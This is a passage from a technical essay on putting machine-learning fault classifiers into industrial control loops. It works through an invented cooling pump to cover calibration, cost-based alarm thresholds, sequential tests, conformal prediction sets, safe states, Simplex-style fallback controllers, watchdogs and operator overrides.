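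Sources agree less about whether the damage can be repaired afterwards. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested tree-based classifiers on five public datasets. SMOTE raised the average ECE from 0.052 to 0.061, and Platt scaling then lowered it to 0.021. But the review cites simulations in which recalibration couldn't always undo the harm. Elkan's formula also failed on the SMOTE models, because artificial examples change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is.

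Discarding healthy examples until the classes were equal harmed calibration far more. On the dataset with 70 common cases for each rare one, ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small size of the remaining training set, about 50 examples. But the comparison set that supports this explanation was also balanced, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of balance.

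None of these studies used machinery data, but the base-rate arithmetic is the same for any classifier. Elkan recommends training on the data without rebalancing them and setting the threshold according to the misclassification costs. But with 12 faulty windows in three million, a network would hardly learn the fault, so a pump supplier has good reason to balance the data. The supplier then has to correct the scores before anyone compares them with a threshold.

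### The cost threshold

Let p be the calibrated probability of a fault. If the controller acts, it wastes C_false whenever the machine is healthy, for an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_false. If it does nothing, the expected loss is p × C_missed. Acting is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

Suppose an unnecessary switch on the invented pump costs 2,000 euros and a missed fault costs 200,000. The threshold is 2,000 / 202,000, or about 1 percent. Ninety-nine unnecessary switches would cost slightly less than one missed fault.

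C_missed must include only the extra loss from failing to act. If the plant has to buy a new bearing either way, C_missed should exclude the bearing's price. Elkan identifies a mistake of this kind in a widely used table of costs for bank loans. The table counts refusing a good customer as a loss of 1 and accepting one as 0, although refusing a customer doesn't change the bank's cash. Measuring every outcome from the same starting point avoids the mistake.

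### What an alarm is worth on the pump

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a fault after an alarm. It multiplies the odds of a fault before the alarm by the ratio of the alarm's probability on a faulty pump to its probability on a healthy one. For the invented pump, that ratio is 0.95 / 0.001 = 950, so one alarm raises the probability of a fault from 3.8 in a million to about 0.36 percent. This is still below the 1 percent threshold, so the controller shouldn't switch, even though a missed fault costs a hundred times as much as a false alarm.

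If errors in successive windows are independent, a second alarm multiplies the odds by 950 again, and the probability rises to about 77 percent. But if false alarms come in bursts, perhaps because of a loose cable, and each has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another, a second alarm is almost as likely on a healthy pump as on a faulty one. It then multiplies the odds by only 0.95 / 0.9, and the probability stays near 0.38 percent.

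These figures apply to a window picked at random from the year, and each fault contributes twelve windows. A controller that acts at the first opportunity responds to each fault only once. If we count each fault once, there are about 3,150 single false alarms for every real fault, or about three false pairs if the errors are independent. The probability of a real fault is then 0.03 percent after one alarm and 24 percent after two. Both ways of counting lead to the same decision here, but they could disagree near the threshold. Counting events is more appropriate because the plant incurs its costs per event.

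### Waiting for several alarms in a row

A persistence rule triggers action only after several fault reports, either in a row or within a set time. The table shows the effect of such a rule on the invented pump. In both false-switch columns, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.001 per window. The missed-deadline column gives the chance that the rule isn't satisfied within the ten usable windows.

| Alarms in a row | Mean time to satisfy the rule in a real fault | Missed deadline | False switches a year, independent errors | False switches a year, bursts |
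|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 seconds | practically never | about 3,150 | 315 |
| 2 | 22 seconds | 1 in 500,000 | 3 | 284 |
| 3 | 33 seconds | 1 in 1,700 | 0.003 | 255 |
| 4 | 46 seconds | 1 in 110 | 0.000003 | 230 |

If errors are independent, requiring three alarms in a row is the best of these rules. False switches would cost about 6 euros a year and missed deadlines about 120. Requiring only two alarms would raise the yearly cost of false switches to about 6,300 euros, while requiring four would raise the yearly cost of missed deadlines to about 1,800.

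The three-alarm rule fails when false alarms come in bursts. The year's false alarms now form about 315 bursts averaging ten windows, and 81 percent of them last at least three windows. The resulting 255 false switches cost about 510,000 euros a year, while the classifier prevents one loss of 200,000 euros, so the plant would save money by disconnecting it. Waiting longer hardly helps, because the controller would need about 32 alarms in a row to get down to one false switch a month. That takes more than five minutes, and the pump has only two.

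Engineers can tell which column applies by counting how often one false alarm follows another in the shadow-mode log. In the burst case, a month's false alarms come from only about 26 separate events. If there are bursts, the best remedy is to find the loose cable causing them. Another is to check each alarm against a measurement that fails for different reasons, such as motor current. Even a mediocre check, with a false alarm in one window out of 100 and the same 0.95 detection probability, would multiply the odds of a real fault by 95 when it confirmed an alarm. The probability of a fault after one alarm would then rise from 0.36 percent to about 26 percent. A second classifier on the same vibration sensor would add much less, because the loose cable would cause false alarms in both.

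Missed faults can cluster too. A detection probability of 0.95 might mean that the classifier misses one window in 20 at random, as assumed in the table, or that it recognises 19 faults out of 20 in every window and never recognises the twentieth, in which case no persistence rule can help with that fault.

### Adding up the evidence

The three-alarm rule starts again from nothing whenever a single window comes back "healthy". A cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total S instead. After each window,

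new S = the larger of 0 and S + ln(P(output | fault) / P(output | healthy)).

On the invented pump, an alarm adds 6.9 to S and a "healthy" label subtracts 3.0. The controller acts when S reaches a limit, say 15. Three alarms in a row take S to 20.6, and two alarms, a miss and another alarm take it to 17.6, so the controller acts in both cases. The effect of an isolated alarm disappears within three windows.

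If errors are independent, this test takes about 32 seconds on average to detect a real fault and causes about 0.01 false switches a year. It causes slightly more false switches than the three-alarm rule, but reduces the chance of missing the deadline from 1 in 1,700 to less than 1 in 300,000. The total can also use the calibrated scores instead of the labels, so that a doubtful window counts for less than a clear one.

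Raising the limit lengthens the detection delay roughly in proportion, while the average time between false alarms grows exponentially. For independent readings with known probabilities, statisticians have proved that no other rule with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter average delay in the worst case. This guarantee doesn't hold if the designer has the probabilities wrong. In the burst case, for example, the second alarm should count for only 0.05, but the test above counts it as 6.9.

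Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, adds up the same evidence but has two limits and stops at whichever it reaches first. If α is the tolerated chance of calling a healthy machine faulty and β the chance of the opposite error, the limits are approximately

ln((1 − β) / α) and ln(β / (1 − α)).

With α at 1 in 100,000 and β at 1 in 1,000, the test's two thresholds are 11.5 and −6.9. Two alarms in a row would end the test with "faulty", and three healthy windows would end it with "healthy". This test suits checks that start at a known time, such as the first minutes after a repair. The cumulative sum is better for continuous monitoring, where the fault can start at any time.

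### Refusing to decide

A classifier can also decline to give a label. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes the standard principle, Chow's rule, which is to give the most probable class only when its probability is high enough. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and d for a refusal, the classifier should refuse whenever the highest probability is below 1 − d. When the penalty for a refusal is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the classifier should answer only if that probability is at least 0.9.

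This rule catches ambiguous windows. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes these from unfamiliar windows, which need a separate check, such as the distance test described earlier.

Designers can choose a confidence threshold by plotting the error rate on the windows the classifier answers against the share of windows it answers. *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) proposes this method for maintenance staff, with an alarm only when the calibrated confidence passes the threshold.

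Baddou and colleagues tested refusal on the Paderborn bearings under changes of speed, torque and radial force. They ran two networks, one of which had added inputs based on the physics of bearing faults. They flagged a prediction for supervision if confidence fell below 0.8 or the two networks disagreed. About 58 percent of predictions needed supervision when the speed changed, compared with less than 17 percent when the radial force changed or the torque fell.

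The speed result is a problem for closed-loop control, because a controller that slows a machine could lose more than half of its diagnoses just after acting. Baddou and colleagues also warn that changes in the signal's strength, rather than its frequencies, can produce confident errors that a refusal threshold would not catch. In their hardest test, a rise in torque, the two networks identified the right fault in only 45 and 69 percent of cases.

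The experiment is narrow. The recordings for each condition came from a single bearing, which was used in both training and testing, and most results come from one training run. The 0.8 threshold was chosen by convention and not tuned to costs.

When a fault must be handled by a deadline, designers have to assign an action to refusal, just as they do to each fault. If the invented pump's classifier refuses for 100 seconds and the controller waits, the result is the same as if the classifier had reported "healthy". CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend setting thresholds at which a plant falls back on non-AI systems. One threshold could be a set number of refusals in a row, after which the pump would depend on its low-flow switch.

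### Sets of labels with a stated coverage

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the true one at a chosen rate, called the coverage. It works with any trained classifier. Engineers take n labelled windows from outside the training data and calculate 1 minus the score of the true class for each. For 95 percent coverage, they sort these numbers from smallest to largest and set q to the one in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 windows, q is the 95th smallest. For a new window, the set contains every class for which 1 minus the score is at most q.

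If the new window comes from the same source as the other 99, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the sorted list, so it has at least a 95 percent chance of being among the lowest 95. This assumes the windows are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. The classifier doesn't need to be good, because a poor one produces larger sets.

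In *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests*, Mei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five networks on bearings from one laboratory and tested them on bearings from another. Accuracy was 24 to 36 percent with four classes to choose from. The conformal sets still met their target coverage, but at 90 percent coverage they contained an average of 3.0 to 3.8 of the four classes, which gives a controller almost no information. The calibration windows came from the second laboratory, so a plant that installs a ready-trained classifier would need labelled faults from its own machines to calibrate it the same way.

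Mei and colleagues call a bearing faulty if its set contains any fault label, and claim that this limits false alarms to the chosen error rate. The rule doesn't guarantee that limit, because a healthy bearing with the set "healthy or ball fault" is covered correctly and still triggers an alarm. With sets this large, at least two in three must contain a fault label. A sounder rule for a controller is to act only when "healthy" is missing from the set. With calibration on healthy windows, a healthy machine then triggers action at no more than the chosen error rate. Even so, a 10 percent error rate would allow up to 864 false alarms a day on the invented pump.

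The guarantee is also an average over all windows, so always answering "healthy" would satisfy it on the invented pump, just as it would give high accuracy. Engineers can calibrate each class separately, but a 95 percent guarantee for a particular fault then needs at least 19 independent examples of that fault. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) adds that an unlucky calibration sample can leave coverage poor. With 99 calibration windows and a 95 percent target, true coverage will typically be off by a couple of percentage points in either direction.

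Dependence between readings weakens the guarantee further. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) measured this on turbofan engine data in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. Their methods predict intervals for numbers, such as remaining life, instead of sets of labels, but the conformal argument is the same. When they calibrated on engines held out of training, a standard conformal method covered 96 percent of cases on new engines. When they drew calibration readings at random from all the training engines, coverage fell to 90 percent, and to 78 percent in the worst band of remaining life. Readings from an engine that the model has already trained on are too easy to predict, so the intervals came out too narrow. The equivalent precaution for a fault classifier is to calibrate on machines that are absent from the training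 data.

Distribution shift does more harm. Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Without a shift, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6 percent of cases on every dataset. Under the most severe shifts, such as concrete older than any in the training data, average coverage fell to between 40 and 75 percent for the 11 methods that always returned a usable interval. The remaining method gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new data, and returns no usable interval when it has too few of them. Its usable intervals mostly achieved the promised coverage, but it returned none in 85 percent of cases.

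A shift detector may not show how serious the problem is. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain tasks that went through the same disruption at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard detectors flagged all eight, but coverage dropped by less than 1 percent on some and more than 70 percent on others.

Current uses on real equipment are modest. For railway point machines, which move the rails at a junction, *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (2025) turns 95 percent conformal sets into a confidence level for the maintenance team. Because the classifier only advises the team, a large set means that someone has to look more closely at the signal. A controller, by contrast, needs a programmed response to every set it might receive, including "healthy or failing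 bearing".

### Matching the action to the certainty

The cost formula gives each action its own threshold, so the controller isn't limited to doing nothing or switching pumps outright. In the hypothetical pump example, the switch has two steps, starting the standby pump and stopping the running one. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 euros for an unnecessary switch comes from starting the standby, and the other 1,800 from stopping and inspecting a healthy pump. Suppose also that a missed fault costs 180,000 euros in lost cooling and 20,000 for the wrecked pump.

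Starting the standby protects the cooling, so the threshold for starting it is 200 / 180,200, or about 0.1 percent. Stopping the running pump saves only the pump, so the threshold for stopping it is 1,800 / 21,800, or about 8 percent. The controller can therefore start the standby on much weaker evidence than it needs to stop the running pump.

| Evidence | Response of the invented pump's controller |
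|---|---|
| One alarm | Save the window, and read flow and motor current at once |
| Two alarms in a row | Start the standby and leave the running pump on |
| Two alarms, and motor current also indicates a fault | Stop the running pump once the standby has reached full flow |
| Two alarms, and motor current looks normal | Run both pumps and call the operator |

In a real fault, two alarms in a row take 22 seconds on average, so the standby usually reaches full flow more than a minute before the damage. This scheme also handles bursts better. With bursts, two alarms in a row would be genuine only about once in 285 times (0.35 percent), a probability high enough to justify starting the standby but far too low to justify a stop. If motor current also indicates a fault, the probability rises to about 25 percent under the error rates assumed earlier, which justifies a stop too. The plant would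 still pay about 57,000 euros a year for about 284 unnecessary starts, which is a good reason to repair the cable.

Each step also needs its own rule for reversing it. If ten minutes pass without another alarm, the controller can shut down the standby, since a mistaken start does little harm. After a stop, the pump still needs an inspection before it restarts. The high threshold for stopping applies only to the classifier's decisions, and a protection system shouldn't wait for the classifier's score to reach it.

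## Designing safe states and independent protection

Even a well-chosen decision rule will sometimes produce the wrong command, and a crashed classifier won't produce any command. The plant then depends on equipment that works without the classifier. Designers have to decide what state that equipment should put the machine in, and for many machines it shouldn't be a complete stop.

### Machines that can stop and machines that can't

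If a machine is safe at standstill, as a press or a conveyor is, engineers can wire it to run only while a permission signal is present. A cut wire or a dead power supply then removes the signal and stops the machine, so most failures of the protection leave the machine in its safe state.

Cooling, ventilation and lubrication systems create a hazard when they stop. A large turbine's oil pump has to keep running after the turbine trips, because the heavy rotor keeps turning for a long time and its bearings need oil until it stops. Protective wiring that stopped the pump when a wire was cut could wreck the turbine. If a machine like this pump loses its signal, it should keep running or its standby should start.

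Some processes can stop safely only in the right order. *Management of Change*, a US Chemical Safety Board bulletin, describes a 1998 case in which a plant lost electric power while filling a drum with hot, tarry oil. The power came back after two hours, but restoring the steam supply took another ten. By then the oil in the pipe between the furnace and the drum had cooled and started to solidify, and the operators couldn't inject steam by the normal route.

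### What a false trip costs

CSB describes startups and shutdowns at refineries and chemical plants as significantly more hazardous than normal operation. Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new ‘Safety Digest’* reports that incidents are five times more likely during startup than during normal operation, and that a 2010 study led by ExxonMobil found that half of all incidents happen during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. EPA (2021), the US environmental regulator, gave a similar warning in an enforcement alert.

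Restarts are hazardous partly because operators have to establish stable flows, levels, temperatures and pressures while many automatic systems are under manual control (CSB, 2005). Of 38 significant incidents that the CSB had investigated since 1998, three during the startup of continuous process equipment killed 22 people and injured more than 170. A planned stop can also go wrong. Safety+Health's *CSB video on refinery explosion highlights hazards of transient operations* describes an explosion in April 2018 at a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, during a scheduled maintenance shutdown.

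These figures come from refineries and chemical plants and include planned startups, so they don't give the risk of one unplanned trip. They do show that the risk isn't zero, and even a small chance of an accident can account for most of the cost of a false trip. Suppose that tripping the equipment cooled by the invented pump costs 5,000 euros in lost output, and that each restart has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident costing 100 million euros. The accident risk adds an expected 10,000 euros to each false trip, bringing its cost to 15,000. If a missed fault costs 200,000 euros, the fault probability needed to justify a trip rises from 2.4 to 7 percent.

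### Safe states for the invented pump

The two safe states here are full flow and a shutdown of the cooled equipment. Suppose a low-flow switch, wired separately from the classifier, starts the standby and shuts down the cooled equipment when the flow falls too far. The designers must then choose a response to each loss.

| What the plant loses | Response |
|---|---|
| Results from the classifier, or the network link to it | Leave the running pump on and call the operator |
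| The vibration sensor | Reject every label, including "healthy", and call the operator |
| The flow measurement that confirms a switch | Run both pumps and stop neither |
| The standby pump | Refuse any automatic stop of the running pump |
| Both pumps | Trip the cooled equipment |

In the first two cases the plant falls back on conventional automation, as CISA and its partners recommend. This is safe but less useful. The low-flow switch reacts only after the flow has dropped, and the standby needs 20 seconds, so a pump failure during the fallback would shut down the cooled equipment. With the classifier working, the standby would usually have taken over without an interruption.

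If the controller loses the classifier only briefly, starting the standby isn't worth the money. With one fault a year and 180,000 euros of lost cooling per fault, the expected loss is at most about 20 euros for each hour without the classifier, while starting the standby costs 200. Starting it makes sense if the repair will take longer than about ten hours. It also makes sense to start it immediately if the classifier stops responding just after reporting a fault, because the same event may have damaged both the pump and the classifier.

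### Authority in one direction

Under a common rule for adding a classifier to a protected machine, the classifier may request a trip but may never delay or cancel one issued by the protection system. The machine trips if either system requests it. The classifier cannot reset or bypass the protection system or change its limits.

Having the classifier confirm each trip breaks this rule and makes the protection more likely to miss real faults, though plants with many false trips may be tempted to do it. Suppose the protection system fails on 1 percent of faults and the classifier misses 5 percent, independently. If a trip needs both, the machine trips on only 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94 percent, of faults. It fails to trip on roughly 6 percent, almost six times as many as with the protection system alone.

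*Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* reports that Canadian nuclear regulation requires complete separation between a plant's safety systems and its control systems. Under such a rule, the classifier can send its request to the ordinary controls, which can stop the machine without any connection to the protection system.

One-way authority, where the classifier can request a stop but can't block one, is enough when a stop is harmless and the protection system measures the hazard directly and acts in time. A bad classifier can then reduce production without making the plant less safe. If a stop is itself dangerous, any false alarm can cause harm, so the classifier's stop requests need conditions.

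Aircraft designers faced this problem with Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighters that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the system's requirements put doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions last. The system must not start a recovery during landing or mid-air refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. Similarly, the invented pump must not stop automatically when it has no standby.

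The rule also covers only trips. A classifier that slows or retunes a machine can push it towards its limits, so that the protection system has to act more often. If that system fails once in 100 demands, and the classifier's commands raise the demands from one a year to ten, the expected interval between failures drops from 100 years to 10. The protection system may also not measure the fault at all. For example, a low-flow switch does not detect a failing bearing.

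### A simple controller in reserve

A machine that has to keep running needs a response other than a trip when its controller goes wrong. Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) describes a design for this, the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

The design has a complex controller, which may contain a neural network and needs no proof of safety, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that chooses between them. At each step:

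1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where that command could take the machine.
3. If the simple controller could still recover the machine from there, the command goes through.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over at once.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the machine reaches its limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine safe starting from it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

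We can find the boundary for the one-variable loop, in which the next deviation is 1.2x + bu. Suppose damage starts at a deviation of 10 and the actuator can give at most 1 unit of command in either direction. From x = 6, a full corrective command gives 1.2 × 6 − 1 = 6.2, then 6.44, and after nine steps the deviation passes 10. The state x = 6 is therefore admissible but not recoverable. With a healthy actuator, the boundary is a deviation of 5, as before.

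A monitor that checks each proposed command can allow any command that keeps the next deviation below 5. A simpler monitor doesn't check the command and is designed for the worst case, a full command in the wrong direction. It has to take over when 1.2x + 1 reaches 5, at x = 3.3. This monitor is easier to verify but takes over sooner than necessary.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) sorts the methods for real machines, which have many variables, into three groups. Engineers can derive a switching formula in advance, which takes almost no computing time but can be overcautious. They can also store an approximation of the recoverable region. Alternatively, the monitor can check during operation whether the machine could still recover. In one variant, it falls back on a stored safe sequence of commands if the check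 takes too long. Checking during operation suits complicated machines, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that a longer forecast is more sensitive to noise.

With this design, engineers can retrain the neural network without repeating the proof, which concerns only the monitor and the simple controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the complex controller.

The best evidence that the approach works comes from aviation. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The complex controller here was a human pilot, but the method of taking over is the same.

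### Where Simplex falls short for faulty machines

The proof assumes that the machine behaves as the engineers modelled it, but a fault classifier matters most when it no longer does. In the one-variable loop, when the faulty actuator has only 30 percent of its strength, the point beyond which the loop cannot recover drops from 5 to 1.5, so a monitor that waits until 3.3 would act too late.

The monitor could take the actuator's condition from the classifier, but then a fault the classifier missed would also make the monitor wrong. Without the classifier, the monitor has to allow for a wrong command acting at full strength and a correction acting at 30 percent, so it has to switch when 1.2x + 1 reaches 1.5, at x = 0.42. Allowing for both a healthy and a faulty actuator cuts the permitted range to an eighth.

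The method also needs a measurement that gives enough warning of the danger. Suppose the cooled equipment needs at least 70 percent of normal flow, and the flow can fall by at most 1 percentage point a second. The standby takes 20 seconds, so a monitor has to start it when the flow reaches 90 percent. This works for a slow blockage, but if a bearing seizes, the flow collapses at once and no flow threshold would start the standby early enough.

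*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three programs run on one computer and its operating system crashes, the monitor and the simple controller stop too. The two trusted parts therefore belong on separate hardware.

### Limiting commands while the diagnosis is uncertain

Identifying a fault takes time, and the machine needs commands in the meantime. One solution is to allow only commands that would keep the machine within its limits under every condition it might be in.

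Suppose the deviation in the one-variable loop is 1 degree and must not exceed 1 degree in either direction. Ignoring the actuator's limit, the command must be between −2.2 and −0.2 if the actuator is healthy, and between about −7.3 and −0.67 if it is faulty. Any command from −2.2 to −0.67 is safe in both cases.

The controller for a faulty actuator would command −3, and a limiter would reduce this to −2.2. If the fault is real, the deviation still falls to 0.54 in one step, compared with 0.3 under the full command. If the diagnosis is a false alarm, the deviation swings to −1 and stays within its limit. Without the limiter, it would reach −1.8 and keep growing.

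A reference governor applies the same idea to the controller's target. *Reference Governor-Based Fault-Tolerant Constrained Control* argues that keeping the machine within its limits is often the most urgent task after a fault, because breaking them can make recovery impossible. Its governor predicts whether a planned series of targets would break a limit, leaving a margin for noise, and changes the targets if they would. Meanwhile, an estimator compares the measurements with a model of each possible fault.

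Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, who designed the scheme, tested it on a simulated Boeing 747 with a damaged tail fin. The scheme has two drawbacks for a plant. The governor commits to a series of targets, so it can't respond to a new request until the series ends. The analysis also assumes that faults never affect the sensors, so it doesn't cover some of the most misleading faults a classifier has to handle.

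### Comparing the predicted effect with the real one

A controller can also check whether an action had the expected effect. In the invented plant, for example, the controller checks the flow before it stops the running pump. The standby pump's motor current gives an earlier sign, because it should rise almost immediately.

Such a comparison tests the diagnosis only if the possible faults would respond differently. Slowing the pump reduces vibration whether the cause is a worn bearing or a blockage, so a fall in vibration doesn't show which diagnosis was right.

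The NAMAC reactor system includes such a check. After the operators or the simulator carry out a recommendation, software compares the fuel temperature estimated from the sensors with the peak that NAMAC predicted. If the two differ by more than a set limit, the software calls for a SCRAM, an emergency reactor shutdown.

That limit is hard to choose. In the main test by Lin and colleagues, the forecast was 664.1 °C, the safety limit was 685 °C, and the estimate from the sensors was wrong by up to 13 degrees. If the estimate can be 13 degrees too high, the check must let it exceed the forecast by more than 13 degrees to avoid shutting down a reactor that is behaving as predicted. If the estimate can be 13 degrees too low, the fuel could reach 685 °C when the estimate is only 672 °C, which is 7.9 degrees above the forecast, so the check needs a limit below 7.9. No single value meets both requirements.

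Lin and colleagues expect the check to catch cases in which NAMAC wrongly classifies an outcome as safe, but they left it out of the tests that produced those cases. The check also uses the same diagnosis network as the recommendation, so an error in that network could corrupt both.

*Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single prediction with upper and lower bounds that allow for noise and disturbances, and uses them to detect sensor and actuator faults in a simulated car with adaptive cruise control. The car is safe if the whole range between the bounds lies within the safe region. If part of the range lies outside it, the car may be in danger or the bounds may be too wide, so a designer also has to choose an action for that case.

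### Checking what a language model proposes

Recent research applies similar checks to software agents built on language models. These models can produce convincing but false recommendations, so ordinary software with fixed rules has to check each recommendation before anything acts on it.

The example closest to fault diagnosis is the industrial maintenance assistant in *IndustryAssetEQA* (Shyalika, Patel and Sheth, 2026), which answers questions about machines such as turbofan engines and hydraulic rigs. A verifier compares each answer with the stored sensor records it cites. A safety gate then blocks answers that fail, logs them and sends them to a person. With the full system, the share of answers that experts judged to contain severe overclaims fell from 28 to 2 percent.

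The assistant's accuracy in predicting whether a repair would raise or lower the risk of failure also rose from about 45 percent to around 90 percent. But a prediction counted as correct if it matched a statistical risk model, and the full system can consult such a model. The result therefore shows that the assistant reports the model faithfully, but not that the model is right about the machine. Shyalika and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since overtaken. Approved answers become work orders or warnings, so the gate has not yet had to stop a bad machine command.

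Belter and Głąbowski (2026) argue in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, a telecommunications paper, that a digital twin can predict what an action will do but doesn't establish whether the controller should allow it under current conditions. Plant engineers could easily confuse these two questions. Belter and Głąbowski also warn that individually acceptable decisions can conflict, and that a change in conditions can invalidate an earlier approval. Their proposed solution is still an initial design without experimental results.

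This conflict could occur in the invented plant. At nine o'clock a maintenance agent proposes dismantling the standby pump, and the gate approves because the running pump is healthy. Ten minutes later the classifier reports a failing bearing in the running pump, and the controller has no pump to switch to. The gate should have stored "running pump healthy" as a condition of its approval and warned the fitters as soon as it stopped being true, although they may already have dismantled the standby by then.

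Some industrial robotics models output movements directly. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) rated 324 of them against 149 criteria for industrial use in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, and even the best met only a fraction of the criteria. Work on monitors for moving machines, such as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), is more relevant to physical commands, but it covers following a route rather than diagnosing a fault.

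### When two safeguards fail together

Adding a safeguard helps only as far as it fails separately from the others. Suppose the invented pump's classifier misses 5 percent of faults and a separate trip fails to act on 1 percent. If the failures are independent, both fail on

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005,

or 0.05 percent of faults. Now suppose that a tenth of the trip's failures come from a sensor that it shares with the classifier, and that a failure of this sensor disables both. The probability becomes

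0.001 + 0.009 × 0.05 = 0.00145,

or about 0.145 percent, nearly three times as high. More than two-thirds of it comes from the shared sensor.

The plant should therefore spend its money on reducing failures from the shared sensor before improving the classifier. Reducing the classifier's misses from 5 percent to 1 percent would lower the combined figure only to 0.109 percent, while halving the proportion of failures that come from the shared sensor would lower it to about 0.098 percent. Even a perfect classifier couldn't bring it below 0.1 percent while the sensor remains shared in this way.

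The same arithmetic weakens the earlier argument for testing two safeguards separately. Two safeguards that each miss 1 fault in 32 would together miss about 1 in 1,000 if they failed independently, but about 1 in 250 if a tenth of one safeguard's failures also disabled the other.

Sensors are the obvious shared part, but a common power supply, an overheated cabinet or a fitter who calibrates both instruments wrongly can have the same effect. Some faults are also hard for both safeguards to detect, even if they share no equipment. Engineers have to look for these causes one by one, and the tenth used here is only an assumption. (What reliability a plant may formally claim for the trip depends on the safety standards.)

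### Watchdogs, latches and handovers

If a classifier crashes, its last label can stay in the controller's memory, and if that label is "healthy", the controller will keep treating the pump as healthy. A watchdog prevents this. The classifier must restart this separate timer with each result, and if the timer runs out, the controller rejects the old label. The hypothetical pump's classifier gives a result every 10 seconds, so a limit of 25 seconds allows for one missed result. If the classifier reports a fault 10 seconds after the fault begins and then stops sending results, the watchdog runs out at 35 seconds. A standby pump started then reaches full flow at 55 seconds, well before the damage occurs at 120 seconds.

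Restarting the timer shows that the program is running, but the program may be classifying the same old sensor data repeatedly. Each result should therefore include the time its sensor data was recorded. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend checking that incoming values are within a reasonable range. Engineers can feed the classifier a recorded fault at regular intervals, with its commands disconnected from the machinery, to confirm that it still reports a fault.

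The designer must decide when normal control may return after a monitor or trip has acted. An unlatched system restores normal control as soon as the danger signal disappears. Near the limit, this can make the machine switch back and forth between normal control and the safe state unless the designer adds a deadband. A latched system stays in its safe state until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

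On the hypothetical pump, a latch prevents a "healthy" label from cancelling a stop. The latch has to stay set through a power cut, or switching the controller off and on would clear it. On machines that must keep working, the latch should keep the standby on.

Switching controllers can disturb the machine even when both are working correctly. Many controllers add up past errors, and an idle controller may hold an outdated total. If the active controller has a valve 60 percent open and the idle one would set it to 20 percent, the valve jumps by 40 percentage points when they switch. Engineers avoid this by making the idle controller track the valve's actual position, so that it starts from 60 percent and moves gradually to its own value. A trip should skip this smoothing because there may not be time for the delay.

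A latched trip usually stays in force until someone who has inspected the machine resets it manually. The reset should only permit a restart, and starting the machine should need a separate command. Otherwise, pressing the reset button could start the pump while a fitter still has a hand inside it.

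## Giving operators an override they can use in time

With a manual reset, a person decides when a tripped machine may run again. Operators also need to be able to step in earlier, for example when the controller is about to switch to a standby pump that they know has a leaking seal. Fitting an override button is easier than making sure the operator beside it can notice the problem, judge it and press the button before the damage is done.

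### Four forms of override

| Form | What the controller does | Result if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Waits for a "yes" before acting | No action |
| Veto | Announces the action and counts down | The action goes ahead |
| Interruption | Acts at once, but lets the operator cancel | The action runs to its end |
| Manual control | Ignores the classifier until a person reconnects it | The machine stays as the operator left it |

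The last column matters most, because sooner or later nobody will respond. For the hypothetical pump, failing to respond to a real fault costs the plant 200,000 euros if the controller needs approval to switch, while failing to respond to a false alarm costs 2,000 euros if the controller switches unless someone objects. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise keeping a human in the loop, but that doesn't determine which design to choose, because both are compatible with the advice.

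When switching pumps, the controller can start the standby at once and let the operator cancel. Once the standby carries the full flow, the controller can count down before stopping the failing pump, which gives the operator time to intervene. Restarting the stopped pump later should require the operator's approval, since the standby is already carrying the flow.

"Cancel" also needs a defined result at every stage. If the operator presses it just after the running pump has stopped, and the controller responds by stopping the standby, the equipment loses its flow. Here, "cancel" should mean that both pumps run until someone decides otherwise, provided both are fit to run.

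### Sixty-seven seconds

Of the 120 seconds before the invented pump is damaged, the three-alarm rule uses 33 on average and the standby needs 20. If the switch needs approval, that leaves

120 − 33 − 20 = 67 seconds

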